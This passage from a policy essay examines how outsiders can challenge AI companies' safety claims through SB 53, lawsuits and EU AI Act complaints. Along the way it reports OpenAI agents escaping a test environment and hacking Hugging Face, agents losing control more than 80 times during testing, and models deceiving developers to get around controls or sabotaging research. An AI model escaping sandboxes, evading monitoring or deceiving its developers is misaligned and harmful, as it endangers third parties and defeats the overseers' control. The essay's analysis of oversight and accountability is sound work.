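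Timing is also a problem. In 2021, NeurIPS took four months to decide on submissions, and in that time a developer may release a newer model. The proposal would therefore be more useful for claims about methods that companies reuse, such as training models to refuse dangerous requests, than for claims about one particular model.

### Should critics give their names?

People who have to sign their criticism may be more careful, but they may also hold back or say nothing. Godlee's experiment tested part of this by asking some reviewers to sign their reports. Signing made no difference to how many of the planted weaknesses they found. But those reviewers knew they were in a study, and none of them was accusing a powerful colleague of fraud.

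The biologist Paul Brookes ran a website called Science-Fraud.org anonymously until early 2013, when somebody revealed his identity and legal threats forced him to close it, according to Retraction Watch's *Does publicly questioning papers lead to more corrections and retractions?* (2014). Brookes later analysed 497 papers whose data people had questioned. Times Higher Education's *Online exposure ‘leads to higher research paper correction rate’* (2014) reports that journals had corrected or retracted the publicly discussed papers about seven times as often as those discussed only in private. The public cases may have been stronger to begin with, but a difference that large suggests that publicity helps. Critics who can't risk being identified will have trouble getting that publicity unless they can post anonymously.

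Many authors feel defenceless against anonymous critics, who could be rivals. Good moderation seems to deal with much of this problem. When Bishop checked the PubPeer comments on papers from British universities over two years, all 345 followed the site's rules. The result might be very different on a site without moderators.

A challenger can also use a lasting pseudonym, as some of the most prolific PubPeer commenters do. Readers can then judge her by her earlier findings without knowing her employer. This works because they can check her evidence themselves, by comparing two images or running a prompt. Readers can't check a verdict based on confidential documents, so the people who deliver it should give their names and disclose who has paid them.

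## Complaints to regulators and lawsuits

A regulator or a court can act on a disputed safety claim only if a law covers the claim. California has had a law aimed directly at such claims since January 2026.

### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws, reproduces the act. The act's main duties fall on companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each company must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, use of outside assessors and the risks from models it uses internally.

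The act makes companies keep the promises they chose to make in their own frameworks. It doesn't set the thresholds or specify what must happen when a model crosses one. Skipping a test breaks the law only if the developer promised that test in its framework. A company can change its framework at any time, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

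When a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card. The company must also give people a way to contact it, though the act doesn't require it to reply. If it redacts anything, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can ask for it later.

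The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a company manages that risk, and whether it follows its framework. The ban applies wherever the company makes the statement, including in a blog post or an interview. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Suppose a company says its filters stop people from getting expert help with a biological weapon, and a researcher finds a jailbreak that defeats them. The company can argue that it had good reason to believe its claim. That defence becomes much weaker if the company repeats the claim after she has emailed it the jailbreak, so her email has some legal value even if nobody replies.

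#### The public's reporting channel

California's Office of Emergency Services must let members of the public report a *critical safety incident*. They give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it briefly and say whether it involved a model in use inside the company. The definition is narrow. It covers:

- theft of, tampering with or other unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury
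- harm on the act's catastrophic scale, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Most challenges, such as a jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm or a weak argument in a risk report, would not qualify as critical safety incidents. The office must review incident reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. The state's public records law doesn't apply to the reports, and the office will publish only anonymised totals, once a year from 2027.

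Even a serious incident can fall outside the definition. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, no disclosure rule required OpenAI to report this, but the company revealed it anyway. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the act to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI had opposed the act before it passed, and Constantin describes the company as the first major AI lab to call for changes to it.

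#### Who can sue

The penalty for violating SB 53 depends on the violation's severity and can't exceed $1 million. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it. Outsiders can send the Attorney General's office evidence, and the act protects some employees who do so, but the office doesn't have to reply. In an American reactor case, an objector who has standing and submits a proper contention gets a ruling from a board. SB 53 also doesn't expressly empower the Attorney General to have a court halt a release or order a company to correct a system card.

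### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it treated as having High cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place safeguards that the framework required at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

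The disputed clause is in a table that lists safeguards for each risk. For High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI wrote: "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". These safeguards protect against the model itself, for example through monitoring that can stop it from sabotaging research. The requirement applies to "large-scale internal deployment", meaning heavy use of the model by OpenAI's own staff, and the clause has no other condition.

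The condition OpenAI relied on is in the risk column, in a passage that begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" and describes models that could get around OpenAI's own sandboxes and monitoring. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction.

In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its monitoring of internal use happened after the fact and wasn't good enough for a formal report on internal safeguards. It did not say that it had met the requirement in some other way. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs together with long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy.

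#### What the clause meant

OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework. The heading of the safeguards column describes its contents as "guidelines" for specific risks, and staff are supposed to work out how a risk could arise and choose safeguards accordingly. The only misalignment risk listed for this level requires autonomy. If the model lacks autonomy, the safeguards would protect against a risk that can't arise.

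But Midas's reading fits the text better. OpenAI included the condition in one column of the table and left it out of the next. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims it might make to show that it is protected against a misaligned model. That suggests the company should make this claim in a safeguards report, for its Safety Advisory Group to assess, rather than use it as a reason to skip the report. Another table already calls for a misalignment report when a model has both long-range autonomy and High capability in any tracked area, so the cybersecurity clause would add very little if it applied only to autonomous models.

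One outside reader summarised the clause before the dispute, when nobody had a stake in what it meant. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* lists misalignment safeguards among the things that High cybersecurity capability triggers, but adds the word "probably". So the clause wasn't perfectly clear, though this reader leaned towards Midas's interpretation. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said on X that the clause didn't look ambiguous to him.

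#### Whether the model had the autonomy

Even under OpenAI's interpretation, it needed good grounds to think the model lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had relied on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts. Midas replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The system card contains evidence for both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Government testers saw it produce new findings after tens of hours of work. But the model needed to succeed only once in 16 attempts to pass a simulation, and it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in a separate test by the security company Irregular.

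OpenAI also handled two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. It also admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy, but treated that lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. The difference is hard to justify, since OpenAI had said it couldn't rule out that the model could automate a cyberattack from start to finish. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that the model was much better at sabotage than its predecessors, and noted that this might weaken safety arguments that rely on a model's lack of capability.

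#### What a court would have to decide

SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements, not failures to follow a framework. OpenAI published its interpretation of the Preparedness Framework in the system card. That would help it against a charge of misleading the public, but not much if a court decided that the framework had required the safeguards. The Attorney General would also have to show that this framework was the one the act made binding at the time.

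OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws". The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Investigators often have good reasons for such secrecy, but Midas couldn't tell from this answer whether the office had opened a case or discarded the complaint.

In July, after the Hugging Face attack, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use, according to Fortune (2026). The attack involved other models, so it doesn't prove that Midas was right in February, but it does show why a dispute about safeguards inside a company should be settled before something goes wrong. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting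 the framework by August.

### The missing risk tiers

Midas's next challenge concerned OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026. The framework states that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" under the California law. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Most have three tiers of increasing danger.

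In September, Midas alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI assigned no risk tiers in the system cards for its GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was "confident" of its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices fit specific regulations.

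OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", reviews the tiers in each category before accepting the remaining risk, and publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports. This stopped short of promising to publish a tier for every model. Read narrowly, it could allow OpenAI to assign the tiers privately and publish other details. But it could also be read to include the tiers, since the tier is the main result of the assessment and SB 53 requires a summary of the results.

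How much this matters depends on the category.

For cyberattacks, little is missing except the tier label, which a reader can work out. The new framework describes Tier 3 in almost the same words that the Preparedness Framework uses for Critical capability, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. The two frameworks also match closely on biological and chemical weapons.

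The complaint is weak on harmful manipulation. The framework describes the company's approach as exploratory and defines no tiers, so the company had no tier to assign. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation either.

OpenAI's new framework defines three tiers of loss-of-control risk. The highest describes a model so stealthy that monitoring can't reliably detect whether it is evading human control. OpenAI says in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk. Midas points out that the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent category, although its category for AI self-improvement partly overlaps. If OpenAI assessed loss of control under its new framework, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment and the results. If it made no such assessment, it failed to do what the framework describes.

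OpenAI's best answer might be that it published the substance under other headings, such as its discussion of alignment and monitoring. It could add that the framework calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". A court would then have to compare what OpenAI published with what the framework describes, instead of searching for the word "tier". OpenAI could have avoided this dispute by including a table in each system card that listed every category with either its tier or the reason for not assigning one.

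If each of the three releases counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court might count them differently. $3 million is about 1/240,000 of the $730 billion valuation that Gallagher gives for OpenAI in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the Midas Project. A public finding that the company had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fines.

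### Two lawsuits in November

Both November lawsuits are in San Francisco Superior Court and use California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets courts order companies to stop them. The law is much older and broader than SB 53. There is no sign that Midas's complaints prompted either suit.

#### The nonprofits' case

On November 12, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, seeking to stop them from developing AI models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). The groups are the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund.

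These groups accept the companies' alarming statements and argue that nobody who believes them should be building such systems, whereas most challenges try to show that a company's reassuring statement is false. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and an investor filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The groups also cite recent incidents in which AI agents acted without authorisation, and allege that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent more.

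Quoting the companies' own words is effective, but an executive's estimate of what might happen is not evidence that a particular practice is illegal now. The groups also have to show that they are entitled to sue. The Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they complain about, and a risk to all of humanity doesn't easily meet that requirement. The recent incidents may therefore help the groups more than the predictions do.

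Using a company's candour as evidence against it may also discourage candour. A company that expects complaints to quote its risk estimates may publish fewer of them, which would leave outsiders with less to challenge.

#### The Attorney General's case

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His office's press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that the company misled and endangered the public. This case depends much more directly on safety claims. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and secure sandboxes.

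Bonta alleges that these assurances were misleading. He says that for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's computers. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. Bonta also alleges that the company violated its internal policies.

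The claim of "constant oversight" will be easier to test than the claim that monitoring was "robust", which people could dispute for years. Records can show whether anyone was watching the agents during the attack. Bonta also relies on the state's public nuisance law, which lets officials ask a court to end conduct that endangers the community. This argument doesn't depend on what OpenAI said.

The complaint also shows that an official can learn things a watchdog can't. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Although the office had subpoenas, it complains that it received mostly public material, blog posts and redacted messages. A private group that could only ask for information would probably have received less.

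#### Where SB 53 comes in

Neither complaint lists SB 53 among the legal bases on its first page. SB 53 could still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices, and a plaintiff can cite a breach of another statute to show that a practice is unlawful. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's civil penalty. It is less clear whether private groups could use a breach of SB 53 to seek an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law.

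The older laws also offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to make changes as well as pay penalties. If the company's testing is as dangerous as he alleges, an order to fix it would benefit the public far more than a $1 million fine.

Both complaints are less than a month old, and what they say about the companies is still only allegation.

### The European Union and New York

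The EU AI Act gives more people a formal right to complain, but the right open to the most people offers the least direct route to a model's developer. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe the Act has been broken can complain to a national market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but the article doesn't guarantee a ruling. The European Commission, not the national authorities, enforces the rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-6 and Claude. A national authority can ask the Commission to act, so a member of the public who complains about one of these models may depend on the authority to make that request.

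Article 89 gives companies that build products on a general-purpose model a direct right to complain about its provider. The company must give its reasons, describe the facts, and identify the rules it thinks the provider has broken. These companies can offer useful evidence because they see how the model behaves in real products, but they may be reluctant to accuse a provider whose model they depend on.

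Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a *qualified alert* if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and require the provider to reduce the risk. A researcher with no right to complain directly could take her findings to the panel's members. She would have to persuade them with her evidence, but she wouldn't need to be a customer of the provider.

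The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect on August 2, 2026. It can restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it, and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $20 billion, the 3% limit is $600 million, or 600 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

Bloomberg reported on December 4, in a story relayed by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The companies may have a defence, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. It is less clear whether that exclusion covers a test in which an agent escapes and damages someone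 else's computers. California's incident rules have a similar weakness.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also serves as its public summary for the EU's code of practice. In it, OpenAI promises to update its report on a model sold in Europe if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". A well-documented challenge could supply those grounds, so the challenger should quote this promise in her submission.

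New York's RAISE Act is closer to SB 53. It requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, as Gallagher notes. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that companies would have 72 hours to report safety incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days. The state's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has a similar framework, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how California should carry out SB 53.

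These state laws may not last. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it.

### Do binding promises make companies promise less?

A company that is liable only for breaking its own promises has a good reason to make them vague. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, published a framework that ruled out releasing a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Critics could see the problem immediately because the threshold was a number. They would have had little to argue about if xAI had promised only "acceptable" honesty.

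Most companies already preferred vague language before the penalties took effect, so the penalties can't be the only reason for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every provider below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, partly because providers used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them.

The best evidence that law makes companies more cautious about their promises is Anthropic's response to SB 53. Shortly before the act took effect, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy it. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding consequences for reaching them. The detailed commitments stayed in the voluntary policy.

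OpenAI's two frameworks differ in a similar way. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it will halt further development of a model with Critical cybersecurity capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes nearly the same capability as Tier 3 but doesn't include a commitment to halt development. Instead, OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations and says it won't deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk unless further measures reduce the risk enough.

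The legal document is broader in other respects, though. It adds harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it covers harm on roughly the same scale as SB 53, whereas the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. So the law seems to have led OpenAI to cover more risks but commit to less about what it would do.

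Anthropic's decision to weaken its voluntary policy is less clear evidence. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the company's commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged the company to reverse this. Fear of SB 53 doesn't explain the change very well, because Anthropic had already chosen a different document for legal compliance. The company's own explanations were about competition. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because crossing a threshold would have forced a costly slowdown. Anthropic's chief scientist said the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors raced ahead.

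The size of the penalty is another reason to doubt that SB 53 is the whole explanation. Gallagher complains that $1 million is too little to deter a large AI company from breaking a promise. If so, it also gives the company little reason to avoid making one. Companies may be more worried about investigations, lawsuits under broader laws and bad publicity, which they would have faced to some extent without SB 53.

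Separating the voluntary and legal documents may also protect companies less than it appears to, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers both. If Anthropic published a detailed voluntary policy and secretly ignored it, the Attorney General could argue that the policy misled the public. Bonta's case against OpenAI similarly relies on public assurances about testing, but under older laws.

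According to Gallagher, the policy writer Dean Ball considers SB 53's flexibility a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good technical rules. He is probably right about detailed tests, but a legislature could leave the details to each company and still require it to state, for each threshold, what it would measure, what result would count as crossing it and what it would do next.

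*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that without change logs and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weaker commitment. SB 53 helps a little by making large developers publish a justification for any material change to the framework the law requires. Critics can compare the old wording with the new and ask what evidence supports the change. But the rule doesn't cover separate voluntary policies, which is where Anthropic had put its strongest promises.
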